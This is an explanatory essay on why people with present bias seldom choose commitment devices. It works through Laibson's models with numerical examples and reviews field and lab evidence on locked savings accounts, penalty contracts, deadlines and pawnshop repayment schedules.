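# The low demand for commitment among people with present bias

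## Why should people with present bias want to restrict their choices, and how many do?

Present bias is the tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now. A person with present bias sincerely plans on Friday to start a diet on Monday, but on Monday would rather start on Tuesday. Economists have studied this pattern in saving, exercise, smoking, drinking and work. Since the 1950s they have also predicted that people who know they will depart from their own plans should want to restrict their choices, and should be willing to pay something to do so. They could lock their savings away until a set date, or give a friend $100 to keep if they skip the gym. Outside experiments, few people make such commitments. The Harvard economist David Laibson set out to explain why in his 2015 paper, *Why Don't Present-Biased Agents Make Commitments?*

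### The prediction

The usual model of present bias starts from utility, a number for how good or bad a period feels to the person living through it. Write u_t for utility in period t. In that period the person tries to make the following sum as large as possible:

U_t = u_t + β(δu_{t+1} + δ²u_{t+2} + δ³u_{t+3} + …)

The factor δ is ordinary impatience, which builds up gradually with distance. From one day to the next it is so close to 1 that Laibson (2018), in *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium*, sets it equal to 1, which leaves

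U_t = u_t + β(u_{t+1} + u_{t+2} + u_{t+3} + …)

The factor β reduces the value of everything later than now by the same proportion, and under present bias it is below 1. A typical estimate is 0.7. A person with that β values a pleasure tomorrow at 70% of the same pleasure today, and she values it equally if it comes the day after tomorrow. Once tomorrow arrives, she values having the pleasure a day later at only 70% of having it immediately, so her ranking of the two days has changed although she has learned nothing new.

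Laibson's lecture gives a numerical example. Effort e causes discomfort of e²/2 on the day she makes it and brings a benefit of e one day later. When she plans today how hard to work tomorrow, both the discomfort and the benefit lie in the future, so β multiplies both. She maximises β(e − e²/2), which gives e = 1 whatever the value of β. Once tomorrow arrives, the discomfort is immediate and β multiplies only the benefit. She now maximises βe − e²/2, which gives e = β, so with β = 0.7 she makes an effort of 0.7 instead of the 1 she planned.

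Without the markdown, which she also leaves out when she looks ahead, the plan has a net benefit of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and what she actually does has a net benefit of 0.7 − 0.245 = 0.455. The difference, 0.045, is her loss from departing from the plan. It is also the most she would pay to bind herself to the plan if the payment is due on the day of the work. If she has to pay when she makes the plan, the limit falls to about 0.03, because the payment is then immediate and the gain is not.

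In general, the loss is (1 − β)²/2, so it shrinks faster than the bias does. When she works 30% less than planned, she loses only 9% of the payoff. With a milder bias, β = 0.9, she works 10% less and loses 1%. So even where binding oneself has no drawbacks, the model implies that many people should want commitment, but most of them only a little. The example is also as favourable to commitment as it could be, because she knows in advance exactly how hard the work will be. Laibson's model of procrastination drops that assumption, which makes the case for commitment much weaker.

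### Who should want it

Laibson traces the analysis of self-control problems, and with it the expected demand for commitment, to Robert Strotz's 1956 paper on inconsistent planning. Phelps and Pollak wrote down the β-δ form in 1968 to describe how one generation weighs the welfare of the next. Behavioural economists later applied it to a single person at different dates, as Ericson and Laibson recount in *Intertemporal Choice* (2018). The standard references for that step are Laibson's 1997 paper and a 1999 paper by Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin.

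Whether people with present bias want commitment depends on how much present bias they expect to have in the future. Let β̂ be the β that a person expects her future selves to have. A sophisticated person has β̂ = β. In the effort example, she foresees that she will do 0.7, so she will accept a free commitment to do 1 and would give up as much as 0.045 to get it. A naive person has β̂ = 1. She expects to carry out her plan, so she sees no benefit in a commitment and will make one only as a by-product of something else she wants, such as when she buys theatre tickets early because the show may sell out.

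Most people are presumably partially naive, with a β̂ above their true β but below 1. If a person's β̂ is 0.85 and her true β is 0.7, she expects to do 0.85 and, by the same formula, values the commitment at about 0.011. She recognizes half of her bias but would pay only a quarter of what the commitment is worth to her. In this example, a free offer should attract everyone except the fully naive, but even a low price could put off many partially naive people.

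Laibson thinks most of the field evidence suggests that people are substantially naive about their present bias. In an experiment by Fedyk that he cites, participants doing a tedious online task had an average β of 0.82. They estimated other participants' β fairly accurately, at 0.87, but put their own at 1.03, which is statistically indistinguishable from no present bias.

### What counts as commitment

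Testing the prediction requires a restriction that people would accept only because of present bias. Laibson therefore uses the term only for "pure" commitment, a restriction on one's own choices that brings no outside benefit. This excludes a retirement account with a tax break, which someone without present bias might open for the tax break, and an account used to keep money out of a spouse's reach. Ericson and Laibson likewise count a smoker who flushes her cigarettes down the toilet, but not a general who burns the bridge behind her army to impress the enemy.

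Bryan, Karlan and Nelson (2009), in *Commitment Contracts*, tried to write a one-line definition of a commitment contract but gave up. They exclude plain advance purchases, moves in a contest with other people, and contracts that pay the person for signing. A loan requires regular payments, much as a savings plan would, but the borrower also receives cash. A definition is difficult because whether an arrangement is a commitment depends on the person's motive as well as its terms. For example, one shopper buys in bulk to save trips to the store, while another commits to eating less by avoiding bulk purchases. They list a long gym membership among the everyday arrangements that people may use to commit themselves.

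*Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2019) uses a stricter definition, in which a commitment contract removes options or imposes a penalty and has no financial upside. A gym contract with a high fixed fee and cheap visits does not qualify, because someone with no self-control problem who expects to go often would find it a good deal. The stricter definition is useful for research because a person without present bias has no reason to sign such a contract, so signing one looks like evidence of both the bias and some awareness of it.

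### The puzzle, and the numbers

Laibson observed in 2015 that researchers can get some participants to commit themselves, but usually only a minority, and that participants rarely agree to pay a significant price to do so. He also observed that very little commitment had appeared in markets without the help of behavioural economists or their students.

In his 2018 lecture, he lists only a few market examples, such as software that blocks websites, like the app Freedom, and alarm clocks that jump off the nightstand. He adds that many people delete apps from their phones to stop themselves using them, and that many Korean consumers turn down free credit. He excludes stickK, a website where people can stake money on their own goals, because behavioural economists founded it. Many products restrict people but bundle the restriction with something else. A mortgage, for example, forces its holder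 to build up savings, but it also buys a house. Ericson and Laibson still list the rarity of pure commitment in markets, and the low willingness to pay for it, among the field's open questions.

Demand for commitment looks rather different in experiments than in markets. Carrera and colleagues collected 33 studies of commitment offers and recorded the share of people who accepted when the offer itself was free. "House money" below is money that the experimenter supplies.

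| What the contract does | What is at stake | Average take-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Penalty for missing the target | Own money | 22% |
| | House money | 47% |
| | Other (such as grades) | 42% |
| | All penalty contracts | 37% |
| Removes options | Own money | 42% |
| | House money or goods | 63% |
| | Other | 43% |
| | All option-removing contracts | 45% |

These averages weight all studies equally, whatever their size. For penalty contracts that put people's own money at stake, take-up ranges from 11% among smokers in the Philippines to 36% among data-entry workers in India. For contracts that remove options, it ranges from 4% to 93%. The 63% figure comes from only two studies, one of which involved children and chocolate.

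People may well commit twice as readily when someone else's money is at risk, as the first two rows suggest, but the table cannot establish this. The own-money figure averages only five studies, including one of smokers, one of patients with high blood pressure and one of data-entry workers, while half of the six house-money studies drew on students or university staff. Some of the gap could come from differences in participants and tasks. People may also accept commitment for other reasons, such as confusion or a wish to please the experimenter. By Carrera and colleagues' count, only 17 of the 33 studies mention that such factors might have affected take-up, and only eight discuss this in depth.

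### What people will pay

*Alcohol and Self-Control* (Schilbach, 2019) gathers results from the few studies that offered commitment both for free and at a price. In most of them, demand drops sharply when people have to pay. In the best-known, by Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015), American students scheduled tedious work over time, and 59% chose to restrict their later choices when doing so was free, but only 9% did when it cost 25 cents. Toussaert found that demand fell from 45% to 21% at a price of 22 cents, and Houser and colleagues found that it fell from 48% to 24% at a dollar.

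In a few studies, demand for commitment was high. Milkman, Minson and Volpp found that 61% of gym members would pay something for a restriction, though Carrera and colleagues point out that participants could not state a negative value, so errors could only raise the figure. In Kenya, 86% of dairy farmers accepted a 15% lower price for their milk to be paid less often.

The main exception is Schilbach's own experiment, with 229 cycle-rickshaw drivers in Chennai, India. He recruited men who drank heavily, about three to nine standard drinks a day, and asked them to come to an office every evening for three weeks and take a breathalyser test. He let a randomly selected third of them choose, a week at a time, how he would pay them. One option rewarded sobriety by paying 60 rupees for a visit with any alcohol in the blood and 120 rupees for a sober visit. The other paid the same amount whatever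 the test result, and he set that amount in turn at 90, 120 and 150 rupees.

The incentive paid 120 rupees for a sober visit and 60 for any other. Choosing it over a flat 90 rupees is weak evidence that a man wanted commitment, since he would earn more from the incentive if he expected to be sober more than half the time. A flat 120 is never worse than the incentive and is better whenever he has been drinking, yet about half the men still chose the incentive. About a third chose it even over a flat 150. These men gave up 30 rupees on every sober visit and 90 on every other, or 10 to 30% of the roughly 300 rupees they earned in a day.

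Misunderstanding is an unlikely explanation. The men made the choice three times during the study, and the share who wanted the incentive rose slightly, if anything. The incentive raised the share of men who turned up sober by 13 percentage points, though the men mostly moved their drinking to later in the evening and drank nearly as much overall.

Schilbach suggests several reasons why demand was so much higher here than elsewhere, without claiming to settle the matter. The average participant had been drinking for more than a decade, long enough to lose any illusions about his self-control, and drinking took a large share of his income. He had also tried the incentive for three days before he first chose. And he was giving up part of a payment from the study, not his own earnings, so it may have felt like a smaller gain rather than a loss. Apart from the reasons Schilbach gives, the expensive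 choices seldom took effect, because he implemented the 90-rupee choice nine times in ten. The men knew that any of their choices might count, but he did not tell them the odds. The experiment is strong evidence that people with a costly and familiar problem will give up money to restrain themselves, but weaker evidence that they would use their wages to pay a company for the service.

Markets sell almost no pure commitment, yet when researchers offer it for free, typically between a fifth and a half of people accept. Whether that take-up is high or low depends on the benchmark. In the effort example, everyone with a β̂ below 1 should accept a free offer, so 45% looks low. Carrera and colleagues call the same take-up rates high, because the theory predicts that hardly anyone should accept once the future is uncertain. Full naivety would explain why markets sell so little commitment, but it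 would also imply that nobody in the experiments should have accepted it.

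## Why might people who know their weakness still refuse to commit?

A person can fully understand her present bias and still turn down a free commitment if she cannot predict how convenient each future day will be. This is the central argument of Laibson's 2015 paper. He started from a model of procrastination that Carroll, Choi and colleagues had developed in *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (2009) to study how employees join company retirement plans. He then let the procrastinator set herself a deadline and calculated when she would choose to do so.

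### A task with an unpredictable cost

Suppose a person has one task that she must do in one go, such as filling in the forms for a retirement plan. The time and trouble it takes, c, varies independently from day to day and is equally likely to fall anywhere between m − s and m + s, where m is the average and s measures the uncertainty (s is √3 times the standard deviation). Each morning she learns that day's c and decides whether to act or wait. She loses L for each day she waits.

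If she acts, she pays c immediately. If she waits, she loses L and still has the task ahead of her. Let V be the total she can expect to pay when she starts a new day with the task undone, including the cost of any further delays. Both L and V lie in the future, so she multiplies them by β. She therefore acts whenever c is no higher than a cutoff c* = β(L + V). V itself depends on the cutoff, because someone who accepts only very easy days will wait longer for one. Solving for both gives

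c* = [(m − s) + √((1 − β)²(m − s)² + 4β(2 − β)sL)] / (2 − β)

V = c*/β − L

Waiting has an advantage when a task is harder on some days than others, so even someone without present bias would wait for a fairly easy day. Present bias makes a person too choosy about the day, so she waits longer than she would have wanted in advance.

Before the first day, she can commit herself to do the task on day one, whatever it turns out to cost. She cannot sign a contract to do it on the first day that costs less than $20, say, because nobody else can observe her costs. Laibson shows that she need not consider later deadlines either, since either a day-one deadline or complete freedom is always best. The deadline has an expected cost of m, so she wants it only if m is less than V. That is the case when L lies between

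(s − (1 − β)m)/(2 − β) and (s + (1 − β)m)/β

Below the lower limit, waiting does little harm compared with how much the task's difficulty varies from day to day. She does better by holding out for an easy day, even though she knows she will hold out too long. Above the upper limit, delay is so harmful that she would do the task on day one even if that day were the hardest possible. The deadline would change nothing, so even the smallest fee would put her off. Without present bias, both limits equal s, so there is no range in which she would commit. The gap between the limits widens as the bias gets stronger.

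### What procrastination and rigidity cost

Laibson sets β at 0.7 and m at $20, roughly the value of an hour at a typical wage. In his main example, s is also $20, so the task costs between $0 and $40, and L is $5 a day. He chose $5 to match the daily loss to a household earning about $61,000 that delays joining a retirement plan in which the employer adds 50 cents per dollar saved, up to 6% of pay. A year's delay would cost the household $1,825. The formulas give the following expected costs.

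| | Does the task if it costs at most | Cost of the task | Cost of delay | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best attainable | $20.00 | $10.00 | $5.00 | $15.00 |
| Present bias, no deadline | $14.68 | $7.34 | $8.63 | $15.97 |
| Deadline on day one | Any amount | $20.00 | $0 | $20.00 |

Her present bias makes her wait 1.7 days on average instead of one. The extra delay costs her $3.63, but she saves $2.66 by doing the task on an easier day, so procrastinating costs her only about $1. The deadline removes all delay but makes her do the task on an average day rather than an easy one, and it leaves her about $4 worse off than procrastinating does. She would want a free deadline only if each day of delay cost her between $10.77 and $37.14.

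Even inside that range, with s at 20, the deadline is worth at most about $1.98 to her, when L is about $22. Laibson puts the price of a commitment contract at $5, which he calls a crude estimate of the hassle of setting it up plus any fee to a company, so nobody in this example would buy one. At $20 an hour, fifteen minutes of paperwork would account for the whole $5.

A $5 contract can sell only if the uncertainty about the task's cost is very small or very large. It can sell if the cost varies by less than about $2.50 either side of $20 and delay costs little. Otherwise, the cost has to vary by more than $159.70 either side of $20, so on some days she would pay over $100 to be allowed to do the task.

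The result does not depend much on β. With s at 20 and β at 0.9, the same calculation gives a maximum value of 20 cents. Estimates of β vary widely, and uncertainty about the reward may be one reason. Reddinger (2024), in *Temptation*, asked workers to divide several hundred counting tasks between two weeks, once two days ahead and again on the first workday. Their average β was 0.58 when they knew their choice would count, but 1.01, which means no present bias, when each choice had only a one-in-ten chance of counting. Even a β of 0.58 raises the maximum value of Laibson's deadline to only about $4.30, which is less than his $5 price.

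### Does the result hold for other contracts?

Carrera and colleagues relax two special assumptions, a uniform cost and a day-one deadline. In their model, a person decides whether to do something with an uncertain cost now and a known benefit later, such as going to the gym. They show that for a broad class of cost distributions, nobody should want any commitment contract once there is a moderate chance that the cost will exceed the benefit. For example, if costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and exceed the benefit at least 20% of the time, nobody with a β̂ of 0.8 or more wants a contract of any kind.

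Suppose a gym visit has a later benefit of $8 and an immediate cost in time and effort that is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $10. Ideally, a person would go whenever the cost is below $8, which is 80% of the time, and her average gain would be $3.20. If her β̂ is 0.8, she expects to go only when the cost is below $6.40, which gives her an average of $3.07. A contract that forced her to go every time would give her $3.00. Compared with the ideal, she expects to lose 13 cents because of her bias, but she would lose 20 cents under the contract because she would have to go even when the cost was above $8.

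She could instead agree to a penalty, which leaves her free to skip the gym on the worst days, but she has to pay it when she does. With a $1 penalty she would go 72% of the time instead of 64%, pay the dollar the other 28% of the time, and lose 18 cents on balance. Someone with a β̂ of 0.6 would lose 29 cents, because she expects to go only 54% of the time even with the penalty, and so to pay it more often. Under this much uncertainty, the more present bias people think they have, the less attractive they should find penalties. That makes it harder to read signing a penalty contract as a sign of self-knowledge.

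The prediction changes when there is little uncertainty. If the cost never exceeds the benefit, anyone with a β̂ below 1 should want a penalty large enough to guarantee she goes. If the cost only occasionally exceeds the benefit, people who think their bias is moderate find penalties appealing, while those who think it is severe still expect to pay them too often.

Commitments to save can be gentler than deadlines. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, looked for the best restriction a person could place on her own spending before she learns how much she will need the money. As in Laibson's model, only she will know how much she needs it. If other people could verify her needs, a contract could specify the right amount for each case.

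Suppose her need will be either ordinary or urgent. If her bias is mild, she can let herself choose between a low and a high amount of spending and trust herself to choose correctly. If it is stronger, she would take the high amount even when her need was ordinary. She can then either allow herself more spending than she would ideally like, so that she still chooses correctly, or fix one amount for both cases. Fixing one amount is best only when β is below the ratio of the ordinary need to the urgent one. With a β of 0.7, she should therefore keep some flexibility if an urgent need makes spending at least 43% more valuable than an ordinary need does.

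When needs can take any value within a range, Amador and colleagues find that the best plan always includes a minimum level of saving. A person gives up nothing useful by ruling out spending so high that she would not approve it in advance even for her most urgent need. So although uncertainty can remove the demand for a day-one deadline or a fixed penalty, a person who understands her bias should still want some minimum on her savings. She may not want it enough to pay for it, though, since a minimum low enough to be harmless will seldom change what she does.

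### People who expect too much of themselves

In the cases so far, refusing to commit has been the right decision, but partially naive people also refuse when a deadline would help them. In Laibson's main example, a person with a β̂ of 0.7 wants a free deadline when L is between $10.77 and $37.14. With a β̂ of 0.85, the range narrows to between $14.78 and $27.06, and with a β̂ of 1 it disappears.

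A less uncertain task shows how much harm this can do. The values of β and m are still 0.7 and $20, but the cost now varies only between $15 and $25 (s = 5), and each day of delay costs $1. A sophisticated person expects to pay $22.30 in total if she stays free, so she gains $2.30 from the deadline. A person with a β̂ of 0.85 thinks she will do the task on any day when it costs up to $17.36. She expects to find such a day within about four days and to pay $19.42 in total. That is less than the $20 she would expect to pay with the deadline, so she declines it.

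She then never does the task. She always expects to do it soon, so waiting one more day looks better than acting now. She would act today only if the task cost less than $14.29, and it never costs less than $15. After three weeks the delay alone has cost her more than the deadline would have, and she keeps losing a dollar a day. This outcome assumes that her β̂ stays at 0.85 no matter how often she fails to follow through. A real person would probably notice the pattern eventually, as the drinkers in Schilbach's experiment may have done after a decade.

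*Asymmetric Naïveté* (Fedyk, 2025) provides some of the most direct evidence of how naive people are. Participants recognized present bias in other people but not in themselves. Those with the widest gap between the two beliefs also tended to expect that they would enjoy the task more, and have more time for it, than others would. In an earlier classroom experiment by Fedyk, described in Laibson's 2018 lecture, students underestimated how late they would hand in an assignment but predicted their classmates' timing much more accurately.

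People who overestimate their future free time could also procrastinate without any present bias. In *Why Do We Procrastinate?*, Breig, Gibson and Shrader (2020) consider a student who plans to work on Monday because she wrongly expects a quiet day. When Monday turns out to be busy, she sensibly puts the work off. Her behaviour looks like present bias, but a commitment would only make her work on a day when she is too busy, so she has no use for one.

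A two-week experiment with 209 students was designed to tell the two causes apart. Each Monday morning, the students divided ten tedious computer tasks between that evening and Wednesday evening, and on Monday evening they could change their minds. They could also choose to make the morning's decision more likely to count, in exchange for doing a varying number of extra tasks. At the start of the second week, a randomly chosen half of the students saw a neutral summary of whether they had moved tasks the week before and how far they had missed their planned bedtimes. A student who learns that she is more present-biased than she thought should want more commitment but still put off just as much work when the evening comes. If she instead learns that she is busier than she thought, she should make more realistic plans.

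Among students who saw no summary, each task put off in the first week was associated with another third of a task put off in the second. This relationship disappeared among those who saw the summary. For each task they had put off, they also became willing to do 0.44 more extra tasks in return for commitment. Breig and colleagues classify 39% of the students who had moved tasks as overoptimistic about their time, 25% as present-biased, 21% as both and 15% as neither.

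These percentages are uncertain because they probably rest on only about thirty people. Only about 30% of the students had moved any tasks in the first week, half of them to the earlier date, and the classification covers only those who saw the summary. The broader finding that beliefs about time matter has better support because it comes from comparing the two randomly chosen groups. In the first week, 28% of students would do at least one extra task to be committed, but 22% would do one to stay flexible. At least some students therefore seem to value their freedom to decide later, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people refuse commitment only because they see no need for it.

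In 2015, Laibson called naivety only a partial explanation for the lack of commitment, because he doubted that many people are completely naive. He gave it more weight in his 2018 lecture. He still lists three conditions for people to choose commitment: enough self-knowledge, little enough uncertainty and a low enough price. But he emphasizes the field evidence for naivety and, for simplicity, assumes that people are fully naive, although he thinks they probably have some awareness of their bias. He also argues that a thriving commitment industry would exist if people were more sophisticated. This is weak evidence, because in his own 2015 model the market for commitment can be empty even when people understand themselves perfectly. Direct measurements of people's beliefs are more convincing evidence of naivety.

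### How far the model reaches

Laibson's figures apply to one task, one kind of deadline and parameters that he chose as plausible. He says that other reasonable values would make commitment the better choice. He also assumes that how hard the task is to do on one day doesn't depend on the day before, which favours flexibility. If a busy day usually meant a busy month, waiting for an easier day would be less attractive and a deadline more so.

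Whether a task is repeated may matter too. Bisin and Hyndman (2019), in *Present-Bias, Procrastination and Deadlines in a Field Experiment*, let students set their own deadlines. Students with present bias procrastinated when they had a single task, as in the model, but controlled themselves when they had a series of tasks. Demand for deadlines was robust (31% to 62% in Carrera and colleagues' tally), but the deadlines did not raise the share of students who finished, and students did not set them optimally.

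These students could get their deadlines for free. Laibson is much less pessimistic about cheap commitments than expensive ones, and he thinks free or nearly free ones may well attract users. He leaves open whether people would see a large benefit in a commitment contract in many realistic situations, since nobody else can observe how hard it is for them to act on a particular day.

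## What do savings and loan experiments show?

A locked savings account is among the least expensive and simplest forms of commitment. The bank already holds the money, and the customer gives up only her access to it. If price and paperwork were the main obstacles to commitment, most people who know about their present bias should accept such an account when a bank offers one.

### A locked account in the Philippines

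Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, offered a savings account with restricted withdrawals to 710 clients of a rural bank in the Philippines. Each client chose either a month or a balance, and could not withdraw money until reaching it. The bank made exceptions only for medical emergencies, deaths in the family and moves out of the area. The account paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary one and required no further deposits after it was opened. Of these clients, 202 (28%) opened one.

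A year later, the average balance of the group that received the offer, including those who declined it, had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more than that of a control group, or about four-fifths of the average starting balance. A minority of clients accounted for this gain, since half of the new accounts received no deposits after the opening 100 pesos. Only six of the 62 clients who had set a target amount reached it within the year.

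Some of the increase may be due to the sales visit. A third group received the same visit and encouragement to set a savings goal, but no locked account. Measured against this group, the average gain from the locked account was smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero. However, clients offered the locked account were 6 percentage points more likely to raise their balance by at least a fifth, so the lock probably helped some of them.

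Ashraf and colleagues also tested whether people with present bias were more likely to open the account. Before the offer, they asked clients to choose between 200 pesos now and 300 in a month, and later in the interview between 200 pesos in six months and 300 in seven. About 28% were less patient in the first choice than in the second, which suggests present bias. Women who answered this way were 16 percentage points more likely than other women to open the account. Among men the difference was 5 points, which could easily be due to chance.

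This is weak evidence for the theory. Even the result for women is only marginally significant, and it appears only when the questions are about money. Similar questions about rice and ice cream did not reliably predict who opened an account, although ice cream should be more tempting than cash. Another 20% of clients were more patient about the immediate choice. Ashraf and colleagues attribute this mostly to noise, and some of the apparent present bias is presumably noise too. The questions also could not show whether people knew about their bias.

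### Why a stricter lock can attract more money

Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2019), in *Which Early Withdrawal Penalty Attracts the Most Deposits*, tested for self-knowledge in a different way. They gave American adults money to divide between an account they could empty at any time and one that restricted withdrawals until a date they chose. The first experiment had 495 participants, who received $50, $100 or $500 by lottery, and the second had 550, who received $100 each. Most participants saw only one version of the restricted account. When both accounts paid 22% interest a year, participants put the following shares of their money into the restricted one.

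| Rule before the chosen date | First experiment | Second experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% penalty for withdrawing | 39% | 46% |
| 20% penalty for withdrawing | 45% | Not offered |
| Withdrawal only in a self-declared emergency | Not offered | 45% |
| No withdrawal | 56% | 54% |

Someone who expects no present bias in herself has no use for limits on withdrawals, so stricter limits can only make an account less attractive to her. A sophisticated person, who foresees her own present bias, may prefer stricter limits. If she expects that she would pay $10 to withdraw $100 when tempted, an account with a 10% penalty would only cost her money. An account that bars early withdrawals would protect her savings, so she can safely put more into it.

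People put more money into the restricted account when its rules were stricter. A wish to please the researchers could explain why they put in some money, but it does not easily explain why they put in more under stricter rules, since they did not know that other versions existed. In the second experiment, another group could use both a 10% penalty account and a no-withdrawal account. They put 16% of their money into the penalty account and 34% into the no-withdrawal account.

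Not everyone wanted their savings restricted, though. When the restricted account paid 23% interest, it attracted about 60% of the money however strict its rules were. The extra interest probably drew people who saw no need for commitment. They would have deposited less under stricter rules, offsetting the larger deposits from people who wanted them.

These experiments don't show how much of their own earnings people would lock away, because participants were dividing up a windfall. Nobody had planned to live on the money, and participants could presumably use their other savings in an emergency, so they gave up little flexibility by locking it away. They also gave up little interest. When the restricted account paid 21%, participants still put 28% of their money into it, but someone with $100 would lose only about 28 cents a year by doing so.

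### Other reasons to lock money away

Take-up varies widely between savings products. In the studies collected by Carrera and colleagues, it was 6% among Malawian tobacco farmers who could lock up part of their harvest income (Brune and colleagues) and 4% to 9% in a study by Afzal and colleagues. It was 65% in Dupas and Robinson's study of savings devices, and 93% among the Kenyan dairy farmers whom Casaburi and Macchiavello offered less frequent payment. Self-knowledge is unlikely to vary that much from place to place, so the features of the products probably matter.

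Some of the popular products have benefits besides commitment. John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, leaves Dupas and Robinson's study out of her review of pure commitments because people without present bias might also want what it offered. A dairy farmer who is paid less often gets a useful lump sum without carrying small amounts to a bank.

People may also lock up money so that relatives and friends cannot ask for it, a motive that Brune and colleagues discuss in their study. In the Philippines, married women were, if anything, less likely than single women to open a locked account, whereas one might expect the opposite if this motive drove demand. This does not rule the motive out, because most single women there live with their extended families, and wives usually hold the household's money.

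The American experiments better test whether people choose commitment to keep money from relatives. Relatives could hardly see the unrestricted account, so a participant did not need the lock to hide her money. Excluding the few participants who lived with another participant did not change the results. This motive may add to demand in communities where people often ask each other for help, but it cannot explain why the American participants preferred the strictest account.

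### Penalties that are too weak

A person who accepts a commitment can still choose the wrong one. John worked with another rural bank in the Philippines and gave each of 913 people a savings plan for an upcoming expense, such as school fees, and a free ordinary account with 100 pesos in it. Half could also turn the plan into a contract with fixed weekly or fortnightly deposits. Those who did so set their own penalty for defaulting, which would go to charity. A quarter could instead open the locked account from Ashraf and colleagues' experiment.

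Of the people offered the contract, 27% signed it, while 42% of those offered the locked account opened one. By the time people needed the money, offering the contract had raised average bank savings by 429 pesos compared with the control group, about three times as much as offering the locked account. Yet 55% of the people who signed a contract defaulted and paid a penalty of 150 to 300 pesos, roughly a day's wage. More than half of the defaults came immediately after people opened the account. Defaults caused by bad luck would have been spread more evenly over the following months, so many of these people had probably misjudged how they would behave.

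Heidhues and Kőszegi showed in theory in 2009 that commitment is likely to harm people who are partially naive. John's model adds unexpected losses of income. To apply it to a simple case, suppose that saving $90 this month would bring a person something worth $100 to her next month. Her β is 0.7, so when the time comes she values the benefit at only $70 and does not save. She would save if not saving cost her at least $20.

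If her β̂ is 0.85, she expects to value the benefit at $85, so she thinks a $5 penalty will be enough. She has reason not to set it higher, because she would owe it even if an emergency stopped her from saving. When the month arrives, she values the benefit at only $70, so she would rather pay the $5 than give up $90. She saves nothing and is $5 worse off than she would have been without the contract.

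A sophisticated person with the same bias would set the penalty at $20, save the money and gain $10. A fully naive person would expect to save without help and sign nothing. A bank could help the partially naive person by requiring a penalty of at least $20, but a $15 minimum would only increase her loss. Knowing a little more about herself could also increase it. With a β̂ of 0.71, she would choose a $19 penalty, which is still too weak, and lose $19.

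When emergencies are common, the same model implies that sophisticated people will turn down commitment. Suppose the person has a 30% chance of losing her income each month. The smallest penalty that works is now about $22. A sophisticated person would expect to pay $6.60 in penalties in emergencies, more than her expected gain of $4.90, so she declines. A person with a β̂ of 0.85 thinks a penalty of about $7.50 is enough. She expects it to cost only $2.30, so she signs and then defaults.

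John's results fit this pattern. Among people with the same level of present bias, those who seemed more aware of it were less likely to sign. When they did sign, they chose higher penalties and defaulted less. Her measure of awareness is indirect because it combines people's choices over time with how tempted they say they feel. People without present bias could also make the same mistake if they were too optimistic about their income.

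Other studies in John's review also suggest that penalty size matters. Among Filipino smokers who staked their savings on quitting, 66% failed the test after six months. Indian data-entry workers who accepted a penalty contract met their targets 97% of the time. The workers chose modest targets, but the researchers set the penalty at half a day's pay.

### Borrowers who turned down a payment schedule

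These experiments leave open whether people who refuse commitment are making a mistake. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (DiTraglia, McIntosh and colleagues, 2026) addresses this question with a 2012 experiment on about 4,500 borrowers at six Mexico City pawnshops. The lender imposed a payment schedule on some borrowers and let others choose.

A customer at these shops leaves gold jewellery and borrows 70% of its value in cash at 7% interest a month. She has 90 days to repay, plus a short grace period, and can pay whenever she likes. If she does not repay in full or renew the loan in time, she loses both the gold and anything she has already paid. This happened with 44% of loans under the standard contract.

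Each day, a computer randomly assigned each shop to offer borrowers the standard contract, a contract with three equal monthly payments, or a choice between the two. Under the monthly contract, anyone who missed a payment owed a fee of 2% of that payment. The contracts were otherwise the same, and borrowers with the standard contract could still pay monthly, so those who trusted themselves to pay on time had no financial reason to choose the monthly contract. Only 11% of borrowers chose it.

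When the schedule was compulsory, borrowers' average costs, including lost gold, fell by 183 pesos, or 19%, and the share who lost their gold fell by 7.7 percentage points. When borrowers could choose, average costs fell by 12 pesos. The gap of 171 pesos comes from the 89% who would decline the schedule, because the other 11% have it in both groups. The compulsory schedule therefore saves those who would decline an average of 192 pesos each (171 / 0.89). This calculation assumes that the schedule works equally well whether borrowers choose it or are required to follow it.

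Borrowers who chose the schedule saved an estimated 112 pesos, but the estimate is too imprecise to show whether they gained more or less than the others. There is no sign that the borrowers who chose the schedule were the ones with the most to gain from it.

The value of flexibility does not seem to explain the refusals. Even if borrowers had to take out another loan at 7% a month to make the early payments, they would still save an average of 107 pesos. DiTraglia and colleagues calculate that impatience alone would justify turning the schedule down only if a borrower's discount rate were more than 1,000% a year.

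Some borrowers may still have been right to refuse. Without strong assumptions, the data show only that at least 28% of all borrowers would save money under the schedule. Lower costs also do not guarantee that borrowers are better off, since some may have badly needed the cash or found the deadlines stressful.

Overconfidence is the most plausible explanation for the low take-up, because borrowers who are sure they will repay see no reason to accept a late fee. On average, borrowers put their chance of recovering their gold at 92%, and 72% were completely certain. Under the standard contract, 42% of those who were certain lost their gold.

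However, borrowers who were certain were no less likely than others to choose the schedule. Present bias did not predict the choice either, though the survey measured it only with hypothetical questions about money. Naivety about present bias could make people overconfident about repaying, but so could overestimating their future income. The experiment is therefore much better evidence that people turn down useful commitments than evidence of why they do.

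The pawnshop experiment also suggests one reason why markets may not supply commitment contracts. DiTraglia and colleagues estimate that the repayment schedule would cut the lender's profit per borrower by 12% to 19%, even after allowing for more repeat business. Pawnshops make more money when borrowers default, so they have little incentive to offer a schedule that few customers want.

### How people end up committed anyway

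Other institutions profit when people follow through. In his 2018 lecture, Laibson points out that many of them restrict people's choices without being asked. Employers set deadlines and demand progress reports, and colleges give surprise quizzes and require attendance. The institutions rarely advertise these restrictions, which people accept along with a job or a degree, much as they accept a mortgage's forced saving along with a house.

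Laibson's explanation is that people often choose an institution by its track record. A naive job applicant who tries to predict her own behaviour expects to work hard anywhere, so she sees deadlines as a nuisance. An employer could exploit her by promising high pay for effort she will not make. But because jobs are complicated, applicants may instead rely on ratings or on what current employees tell them.

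In the effort example, a worker is better off if her employer holds her to her plan than if she can slack off (a net benefit of 0.5 against 0.455). Looking back, she no longer gives extra weight to the discomfort of working, so she rates the stricter employer higher. A naive applicant who follows the ratings will choose that employer without knowing why its staff are happier. Once she has started, the difficulty of changing jobs keeps her from leaving when the work feels unpleasant.

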